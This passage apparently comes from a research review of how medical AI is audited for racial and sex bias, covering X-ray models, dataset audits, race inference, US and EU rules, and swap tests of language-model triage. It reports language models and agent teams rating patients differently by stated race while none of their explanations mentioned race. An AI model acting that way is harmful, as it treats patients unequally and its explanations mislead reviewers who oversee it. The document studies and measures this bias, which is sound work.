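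The comparison with radiologists has three weaknesses. First, each radiologist uses their own cut-off, and gaps change with the cut-off, so some of the difference may reflect how cautious the radiologists were. Second, radiologists also supplied the reference labels. If radiologists in general tend to overlook disease in one group, the benchmark radiologists and the reference labels would share that error, and the radiologists would look fairer than they are. The third and most serious weakness is the small number of images from Black patients. They make up about 5% of CheXpert images. If the test set has a similar share, it contains about 36 such images, and only those showing a given disease count towards the miss rate for that disease.

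The paper's statistics make the evidence look firmer than it is. The p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but the paper does not explain what its rank test compared. In a larger test on 39,053 images from Spain, the rate of missed disease differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding. If half came from each sex, the usual formula would give a margin of error of at least 12 points, not the reported margin of about 2. The largest of 48 gaps is also likely to be an overestimate, because chance helped to make it the largest.

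Yang and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because CheXzero encodes demographic information. A probe could identify Black patients from the model's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.78, but they did not test whether CheXzero's diagnoses depend on that information.

### Auditing the data before training

Auditors can also examine a dataset for bias before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built for this purpose. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for images, to text and tables.

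G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. In the running example, with equally large groups, uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.722 bits for a patient whose group is unknown and 0.675 bits once the group is known, so the group provides 0.047 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image, text or record. Where the disease shapes the data, as in an X-ray, they train a separate network for each diagnosis, so that it can't get at the attribute through the diagnosis. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

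They applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image height are probably proxies for the clinic and its camera. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers. Cancer clinics often photograph lesions next to a ruler, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. It can then fail on smartphone photographs without one.

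Clinical specialty was more likely than race or sex to be a shortcut in two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in hospital notes. A model that uses this shortcut could still treat groups unequally, because the mix of patients differs between specialties. In this dataset, all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the team added artificial marks to the skin images. The marks correlated with the label about as strongly as the real attributes did, and the team then reversed that correlation in the test images. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the marks were always visible and a correlation is unlikely to reverse completely at a real hospital.

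G-AUDIT can suggest what to investigate, but it doesn't test any finished model, and it can score only recorded attributes. A high score may also be harmless, since some attributes, such as age, do affect the risk of skin cancer. A low score is even easier to misread. The zero for skin colour means that knowing a patient's skin colour didn't help predict whether the lesion was malignant. If a dataset contains only a few patients with dark skin, a model could fail on most of them without raising that score, and only an outcome audit would reveal those failures.

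### What is known about products on the market

The FDA had authorised 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of such devices, which found that fewer than 4% came with any information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups, and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. Even when a maker states how many Black patients took part in a test, a hospital can't tell from that number how often the device was wrong about them.

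*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) was meant to review studies of FDA-cleared imaging tools that reported results for each racial group. Many of its 27 studies don't fit that description. One concerns waiting times in children's emergency departments, and another concerns the prediction of sepsis. Its conclusion that several studies found worse performance for minority patients is therefore weak evidence about cleared products. It lists two earlier reviews, from 2023 and 2024, that also found gaps in what makers report about race and ethnicity.

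The wider research literature doesn't yet provide the missing evidence. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) reviewed 87 publications and found that only seven described monitoring fairness after a model went into use. Five of the studies defined their measures clearly enough to compare, but their definitions differed too much for Alluhaibi to combine the results into an average gap. One person did most of the screening and all of the data extraction, so the counts may contain errors.

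A hospital may have to run its own audit to learn how a product performs on its patients, and it will probably detect only large gaps. With 200 ill patients in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points, such as miss rates of 20% and 32%.

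## Can an audit be run when patients' groups are not recorded?

An outcome audit depends on knowing each patient's group. Medical records almost always give sex and age, but race is often missing. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites a 2011 paper reporting that US health plans and care providers lacked race and ethnicity data on most of their members and patients. Collecting the data was expensive, and some people withheld it because they feared discrimination. An auditor checking a network for racial bias may therefore be unable to look up a patient's race, even if the network can infer it from an X-ray.

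### Filling in the missing group

An auditor can infer race from a patient's name and address, infer it from the scan, or look for it in another organisation's records.

The best-known method for names and addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of everyone in the US census with the patient's surname, and then adjusts for where the patient lives:

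P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a patient's surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the patient's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the patient's chance of being Black is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

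Health researchers have used BISG widely to study disparities in care. A US regulator also used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, and the bank settled for $98 million. But the probabilities can leave a person's race uncertain. In an example from Kallus and colleagues, a person named Jones in one San Francisco ZIP code has a 47% chance of being White and a 31% chance of being Asian or a Pacific Islander. An auditor who needs a definite label has to choose a threshold, such as 80%, and leave out everyone whose highest probability is below it. Kallus and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the measured gap depends heavily on the threshold.

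Inferring race from the scan looks more promising, because networks trained to do this perform well even on chest X-rays from another hospital. However, the race labels would then come from the same images as the disease model's predictions, so a fault in an image could cause errors in both. The labels may also partly reflect how the X-ray was taken, as in Lotter's study, or the patient's sex, as in Duffy and colleagues' ultrasound experiments. If they reflect sex, the auditor would partly be comparing men with women.

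Linkage avoids guessing patients' race by matching them to records that already include it, such as those of an insurer or another hospital. The two sets of records need a shared identifier. Patients who can't be matched may also differ from the rest. Suppose a model misses 300 of 1,000 ill patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The auditor can't match 200 of the ill patients in group A, including 100 the model missed, or 50 in group B, including 10 it missed. Among the matched patients, the miss rates are 25% and 20%, so the measured gap is 5 percentage points instead of the true 10.

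### How labelling mistakes change the gap

Inferred labels distort the gap even when every patient has one. Suppose the label is right for a random 90% of each group in the same example. The patients labelled A are then 900 from group A, with a miss rate of 30%, and 100 from group B, with a miss rate of 20%. Together they have a miss rate of 29%. The patients labelled B have a miss rate of 21%, so the audit shows a gap of 8 points instead of 10. If the label is right only 75% of the time, the rates are 27.5% and 22.5%, and the gap is 5 points. The general formula is

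apparent gap = true gap × (r_A + r_B − 1),

where r_A is the share of patients labelled A who really belong to group A, and r_B is the same for group B. An auditor who knows both shares can correct for the shrinkage, in this case by dividing 8 by 0.8. But a smaller apparent gap is harder to tell from chance, and halving it means that the audit needs about four times as many patients.

The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If group A makes up 5% of ill patients and the label is still right for 90% of each group, only 32% of the patients labelled A belong to group A. The audit would show a gap of about 3 points.

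These calculations assume the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors. In the next table, the label is always right for 90% of each group and the true gap is always 10 points, but which patients are mislabelled varies.

| Patients with the wrong label | Missed among those labelled A | Missed among those labelled B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of each group | 29% | 21% | 8 points |
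| Those who live in the other group's neighbourhood | 31.25% | 18.75% | 12.5 points |
| Blurred images from group A, sharp images from group B | 24% | 26% | −2 points |

In the neighbourhood example, the auditor infers each patient's group from their address, and each neighbourhood has its own hospital. The model misses 31.25% of ill patients at one hospital and 18.75% at the other, whatever their group. A tenth of each group lives in the other group's neighbourhood, so the groups' true miss rates are still 30% and 20%. The auditor overstates the gap, at 12.5 percentage points instead of 10, because address identifies every patient's hospital correctly but gets some patients' group wrong.

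Similar errors occur with real data. US lenders may record race for mortgages, so researchers can compare gaps based on inferred race with the true gaps. Kallus and colleagues cite two such studies, both of which found that inferred race tends to overstate the gap. Chen and colleagues traced the error to the way race, place and lending decisions depend on one another.

In the example with blurred images, a network infers each patient's group from the X-ray and tends to label blurred images as group B. It mislabels 100 patients from group A, whose images are blurred, and 100 from group B, whose images are unusually sharp. The disease model misses the disease in 70 of these group A patients but only 10 of these group B patients. In the audit, the model then appears to serve group B slightly worse, when it actually serves group A much worse.

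Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each patient to one group. A patient with a 73% chance of being Black then counts as 0.73 of a Black patient and 0.27 of a White one. Kallus and colleagues prove that the data determine the true gap if, among people with the same surname and address, race is unrelated to both the diagnosis and the model's output. That condition holds in the neighbourhood example, where weighting gives the correct gap of 10 points. If the model instead misses 30% of group A and 20% of group B in both neighbourhoods, the true gap is still 10 points, but weighting gives 6.4.

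Kallus and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic in most cases, since a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that links race to outcomes. The condition is a particular problem for an audit of an X-ray model. If the model inferred race from the image and used it, patients of different races in the same neighbourhood would get different results. By assuming the condition holds, the auditor would rule out the problem the audit is meant to find.

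### Bounding the gap

Instead of giving a single estimate, Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. The auditor has one dataset with addresses, diagnoses and model outputs but no race, and another, such as the census, with addresses and race but no outcomes. For ill patients in one neighbourhood, let a be the share who belong to group A and m the share the model missed. Nobody knows how many patients are in both categories, but their share must lie between

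max(0, a + m − 1) and min(a, m).

Suppose a neighbourhood has 900 ill patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the model misses 290 of them. At most 100 of the missed patients can come from group B, so between 190 and 290 come from group A. In a second neighbourhood, with 100 ill patients from group A and 900 from group B, the model misses 210, of whom between 0 and 100 come from group A. Across both neighbourhoods, the model misses between 190 and 390 of the 1,000 ill patients in group A, and the rest of the 500 missed patients come from group B. Group A's miss rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than group B's to 28 percentage points higher.

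Auditing more patients would not narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues prove that even unlimited data leave the gap uncertain unless the address, or whatever else the auditor uses, perfectly predicts either the group or the outcomes. A better predictor would narrow the range. If 99% of the ill patients in each neighbourhood belonged to one group, and the true miss rates were still 30% and 20%, the range would be 7.8 to 11.8 points. The auditor could be sure that group A was worse off only if that share were above about 95.5%.

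Real audits are harder than this example because the census gives the racial mix of all residents, not of patients with the disease. If the disease is more common in one group, the two mixes differ, and the auditor also has to account for the difference.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on mortgage lending and on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In the lending data, location and income were poor predictors of race, so the ranges were wide. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. In the warfarin data, genetic information predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow. The warfarin example is closer to a clinical audit, but hospitals rarely have genetic data on everyone they X-ray, so an audit of an X-ray model would probably have wide ranges like those for lending. A wide range can still show that a gap exists if it excludes zero, and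 otherwise it shows that a single estimate would be unreliable.

### Asking patients

A hospital could instead ask a sample of patients for their race. If the true miss rates were 30% and 20%, about 290 ill patients from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The hospital could use inferred race to decide whom to ask, which would help it find enough people from a small group. The audit itself would use only the patients' answers, weighted to allow for how the hospital chose whom to ask. People who decline to answer could still bias the result.

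Asking also lets patients refuse. A patient who left the question blank for fear of discrimination has made a choice, and inferring the answer from an X-ray overrides it. Inferring race also creates new sensitive records, and patients can't correct mistakes in them if they don't know the records exist. But patients who refuse may be among those a biased model harms, and they lose out if nobody checks it. A hospital that infers race can reduce the risk by letting only the auditors see the labels, publishing only group totals, and deleting the labels afterwards. It should also keep the labels out of patients' medical records, where a doctor could mistake a guess for something the patient said.

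Recorded race can be unreliable too, because reception staff may infer it from a patient's appearance or name. Hospitals also use different categories, which is why Gichoya and colleagues had to leave Hispanic patients out of their study.

Broad categories can completely hide a difference in error rates. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill White patients. Among ill patients recorded as "Asian", it misses 15% of a group that makes up three quarters of them and 35% of the rest. The average for Asian patients is also 20%, so an audit comparing the two categories finds no difference. Runquist (2026) notes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that the evidence on racial bias in US health care AI mostly concerns Black patients and that there are gaps for other groups.

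### What US and EU rules require

Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the US federal regulations covers discrimination through clinical AI and other tools that support clinical decisions, automated or not (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024, as it stood on 16 July 2026). It forbids health programmes that receive federal money to use such tools in ways that discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 these programmes have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

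A kidney formula with a race multiplier clearly falls under the duty to identify tools. An X-ray network that infers race may not, because pixels are not obviously inputs that "measure" race. The general ban on discrimination still covers the network. The section does not require hospitals to audit error rates or record patients' race.

The surrounding law became narrower in 2026. After a court ruled against the gender-identity provisions of the wider regulation, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect. In July, HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unintended harm that falls more heavily on one group) under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional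 discrimination.

The July change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), so section 92.210 remains in place. But that section is part of a regulation that relies partly on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and for its enforcement. The section also does not state whether an unintended gap counts as discrimination. It is therefore unclear whether a racial gap found in an audit would put a hospital in breach without evidence of intent. The July change also removed a provision that let funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups, which may make hospitals more cautious about setting different cut-offs by race.

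Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to prevent and correct them. This can require data on racial or ethnic origin, which EU privacy law restricts more tightly than data on sex or age. The Act therefore allowed them to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. For example, they must show that other data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

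In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The same safeguards apply, and use of the data must be strictly necessary. Article 4a does not require anyone to collect the data, so a hospital with no record of its patients' ethnicity would still have to ask them or infer it.

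The same regulation postponed the duties themselves, and many of the rules for high-risk systems will now start in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some medical products may also have fewer duties. A new clause, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit requirements, including those in Article 10, for certain products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The original Act counted medical devices among these products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements the clause affects.

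## How are language models audited when the text reveals the patient's group?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read a case summary and suggest how urgently the patient needs care. If the summary describes "a 47-year-old Black male", an auditor can replace only the word "Black" and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work for X-rays, because the auditor can't change the patient's race in the image. The rest of a text may also hint at the patient's group, and deleting the explicit words leaves those hints in place.

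### What notes reveal without naming race

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how well models could recover a patient's race from nursing notes that no longer stated it. They used notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients from one hospital in Boston and one in New York. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in New York also neighbourhoods and area codes. Models trained on the remaining text distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When the researchers also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73.

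Some of the words that indicated a patient's race were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma, for example, indicated Black patients. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" indicated White patients. Nurses should look for these signs in everyone, so they may be missing them on darker skin. In Boston, "difficult" indicated Black patients. It sometimes described the patient, but it also appeared in "difficult stick", which means someone whose veins are hard to reach with a needle. Deleting every such word would remove clinical information too.

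Doctors did little better than chance at the same task. Adam and colleagues showed ten notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The researchers had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would also have scored about 50% on those ten. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model was better than the doctors.

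The team then simulated the harm this could do. They gave half of the patients an invented condition, unrelated to race, and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 30-point gap in the training decisions produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce a bias even when racial terms are removed from the notes, but it does not measure how often this happens with real decisions.

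### Swapping the stated group

An attribute-swap test works as follows:

1. Choose cases in which the attribute should not affect the answer. A test of gender would leave out pregnancy, for example.
2. Write versions of each case that differ only in the stated group.
3. Give the model each version with the same instructions.
4. Count how often the answers differ (the flip rate) and which group gets the more urgent care.
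5. Run some identical texts twice, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

In the largest test of this kind up to 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments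 about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

Random variation can look like bias if the auditor counts only flips, which are ratings that change when the patient's group is changed. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases. Five models rated each version on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table gives the flip rate under three conditions. The number in brackets is the ratio of flips that rated the woman as less urgent to flips that rated the man as less urgent, so 1 means the two were equally common.

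| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (1.34) | 11.7% (1.10) | 0.5% (1.22) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (2.15) | 11.3% (2.12) | 11.9% (1.00) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (0.92) | 34.3% (1.05) | 13.5% (0.93) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (1.11) | 38.1% (0.80) | 4.8% (0.99) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (0.92) | 48.9% (0.96) | 63.5% (0.99) |

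Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, so the flips in the last column are probably noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, these flips were about as common as under ordinary instructions, or more common, so these models' original flip rates are weak evidence about how gender affects their answers. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer for 0.4% of identical texts.

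The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random variation should produce about as many flips against women as against men. Under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man's in 3.8%. That imbalance disappeared when the identifying details were removed. DeepSeek would still have passed a comparison of group averages, because the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point limit Young and Matthews had set in advance.

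### Teams that agree on a biased answer

Developers also combine several copies of a model, called agents, into a team that discusses each case, hoping the agents will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. They built 20 teams from five models and four layouts, with five agents per team. The agents first rated a patient independently, then revised their ratings over two rounds after seeing ratings from other agents. The layout determined which ratings each agent saw: all of them, those of two neighbours, those of the previous agent in a chain, or those that passed through a central agent. A final step combined the five ratings into one decision.

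Each team rated 120 real emergency cases three times, in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version than for the White one, and in the other three the averages were equal. Each team's average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. Across about 7,200 pairs of decisions, the Black version was rated more urgent in 438 and the White version in 121, and the rest matched.

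In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five agents assigned the White version to level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but after one round of discussion all five chose level 2. The bias remained after discussion because most of the agents shared it.

Comparing accuracy would have missed the problem, because the average error for the two versions never differed by more than 0.044 of a level on the 60 cases with a reference rating. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the reference did, so rating the Black version as more urgent often brought it closer to the reference. Reading the models' explanations would also have missed it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two of the models and asked every agent to explain its decision, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions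 mentioned race.

A swap test can detect such small effects because it compares each case with itself. If 8% of pairs differ by one level, about 240 cases give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05. An audit of real patients needs many more cases because triage levels vary from patient to patient. In the emergency records that both studies used, the standard deviation is about 0.7, so detecting the same gap would take about 3,100 patients in each group, and differences in illness between the groups could still explain it.

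The count of 57 out of 60 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the runs used the same 120 cases. The models rated the Black version as more urgent in only about seven cases per run, and these could be mostly the same borderline cases each time. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests. All five models are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to stronger models. A team made up of all five models had a smaller gap (0.017), but the gap was still in the same direction in every run.

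### What a changed answer establishes

If a model's answers differ consistently between versions of a record, the changed words caused the difference, since nothing else changed. An outcome audit can't show this cause. But the auditor still needs to know which of the changed words were responsible. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender word and kept the name, DeepSeek still showed bias against women (a ratio of 1.57), while Gemini showed bias only when the name changed as well. A test that uses names may therefore not predict how a model treats records without them.

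The test also doesn't show which of the two answers is right. If the man with the fever belonged at level 2, the team harmed the White patient by making him wait. If he belonged at level 3, the team moved the Black patient ahead of people who needed care more. Wang and colleagues argue that favouring a group is harmful in either case, since emergency departments have limited capacity and care should depend on need. That is a good reason to want the same answer for both patients, but measuring the harm would require knowing what happened to patients. When the patient's age or sex is changed instead, a different answer may be correct.

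Swapping the stated race in a record also does not show how a model responds to implied race. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added indirect cues to 220 emergency records, such as the patient's insurance or how the patient reached the hospital. Each of the 32 cues had a favourable and an unfavourable wording. For about three quarters of the cues, the model's urgency rating differed significantly between the two wordings. Sometimes both wordings moved the rating in the same direction, which suggests that the model responded more to the cue's topic than to whether the wording was favourable.

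Arrival by ambulance made the model rate patients as more urgent, and White patients in these records came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same triage level. Suppose arriving by ambulance raises the model's rating by 0.2 of a level, and 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients arrive that way. The model would then rate White patients 0.02 of a level more urgent than Black patients on average, even if it ignored stated race. Changing "Black" to "White" in the text would not detect this difference, because both versions still mention the ambulance.

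Zhang's study covers only one small model, GPT-4o mini, and some of the cues could matter medically, since a patient who left hospital two weeks ago may well be at higher risk. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, likewise caution that not every change in an answer means the same thing. They added one phrase at a time to descriptions of 352 children's emergency visits, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter, and compared each answer with the answer to the original description. This design can't separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from the effect of adding any phrase. Comparing two opposite phrases, as Zhang did, avoids that problem.

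### Telling a model to ignore the attribute

The simplest way to try to remove a patient's group from a model's decisions is to tell the model to ignore it. Aljohani and colleagues told ten open models to use only clinical severity and to ignore a list of details that included race, language and insurance, but the models' ratings still changed when those details appeared. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons, but in only 5.3% after the researchers trained it further on triage examples. However, most of those examples used ratings from nurses. If the nurses had treated groups differently, the model could have learned to do the same from implied cues, as in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, and still look stable when a stated attribute changes.

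Other results with instructions are mixed. In Omar and colleagues' study, a prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX. In Young and Matthews' tests, telling models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's bias against women but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. It also roughly tripled Mistral's flip rate and quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. With the instruction, those two models showed little or no bias against women, so it may mainly have made their answers more erratic. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their agreement with human triage in all five cases and raised the flip rate in four.

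Wang and colleagues tried adding a fairness instruction to the step that combines the agents' ratings, and separately tried hiding race from that step alone. Neither changed the racial gap by more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, race had already affected the agents' ratings. Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

Deleting the attribute before any agent reads the case is more reliable. If all versions become the same text, stated race can't cause a difference. Wang and colleagues found that deletion barely affected accuracy, but they prefer to give each agent a different version of the case and let discussion bring the agents' ratings together. In teams where every agent saw all the others' ratings, the gap between the agents who read the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. In chains, it widened for three of the five models. The team's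 final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race under this method either, so the main reason to prefer it would be that it also helps with implied race. Wang and colleagues suggest that it might, but did not test this.

Deleting patient details can also remove useful information. When Young and Matthews removed name, gender and age, DeepSeek's agreement with human triage fell from 0.535 to 0.446, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini's fell less, from 0.598 to 0.584. Some of that loss may come from removing age, which matters medically.

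Adding steps to the process has not solved the problem either. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026), a workflow of AI agents reduced the average difference between racial groups on one benchmark from 0.26 to 0.16, but its rate of detected bias rose from zero to 1.7%.

### Editing features inside the model

Developers can also try to remove the attribute from the numbers a language model computes as it reads. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. It approximates the model's internal list of numbers h as

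h ≈ Wz + b,

where z records how active each feature is, W holds the pattern of numbers that each feature contributes, and b is a constant. To remove a feature, the researchers set its entry in z to zero and rebuilt h.

The researchers studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found a feature in each that was more active on hospital notes about Black patients, although only 4.3% of the notes stated race. The feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine and, in the smaller model, imprisonment. When the researchers made it more active, the share of patients the models rated as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. They chose the strength of the change partly by how often it produced that answer, so these figures overstate the effect in ordinary use. A similar change to features for White patients had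 little effect. Race never appeared in the models' stated reasoning.

Removing the feature worked well on an artificial task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%.

Removing features related to race did much less when the models judged real notes or detailed cases. Before removal, changing a patient's stated race from White to Black raised the larger model's log-odds of reporting a risk of uterine fibroids by 0.51, which would raise a 20% probability to 29%. Removing nine features reduced that difference by only 0.05. Across five tests, which also covered cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy and pain relief, removal slightly reduced the racial difference in two and had no effect in three. A simple instruction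 not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four tests, but overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that when a model reads realistic text, it spreads race across many features and mixes it with clinical concepts. An earlier study of another model, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), fits this explanation. Changing a single middle layer consistently changed a patient's gender in the generated text, but race was spread over several layers and words, and the researchers could only partly change it. Linear erasure doesn't depend on finding the right features, but its guarantee covers only linear probes, and a language model passes the edited numbers through many further nonlinear layers. After either kind of edit, a developer would still have to repeat the swap test on the clinical task itself, since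 success with invented patients did not carry over to real notes.
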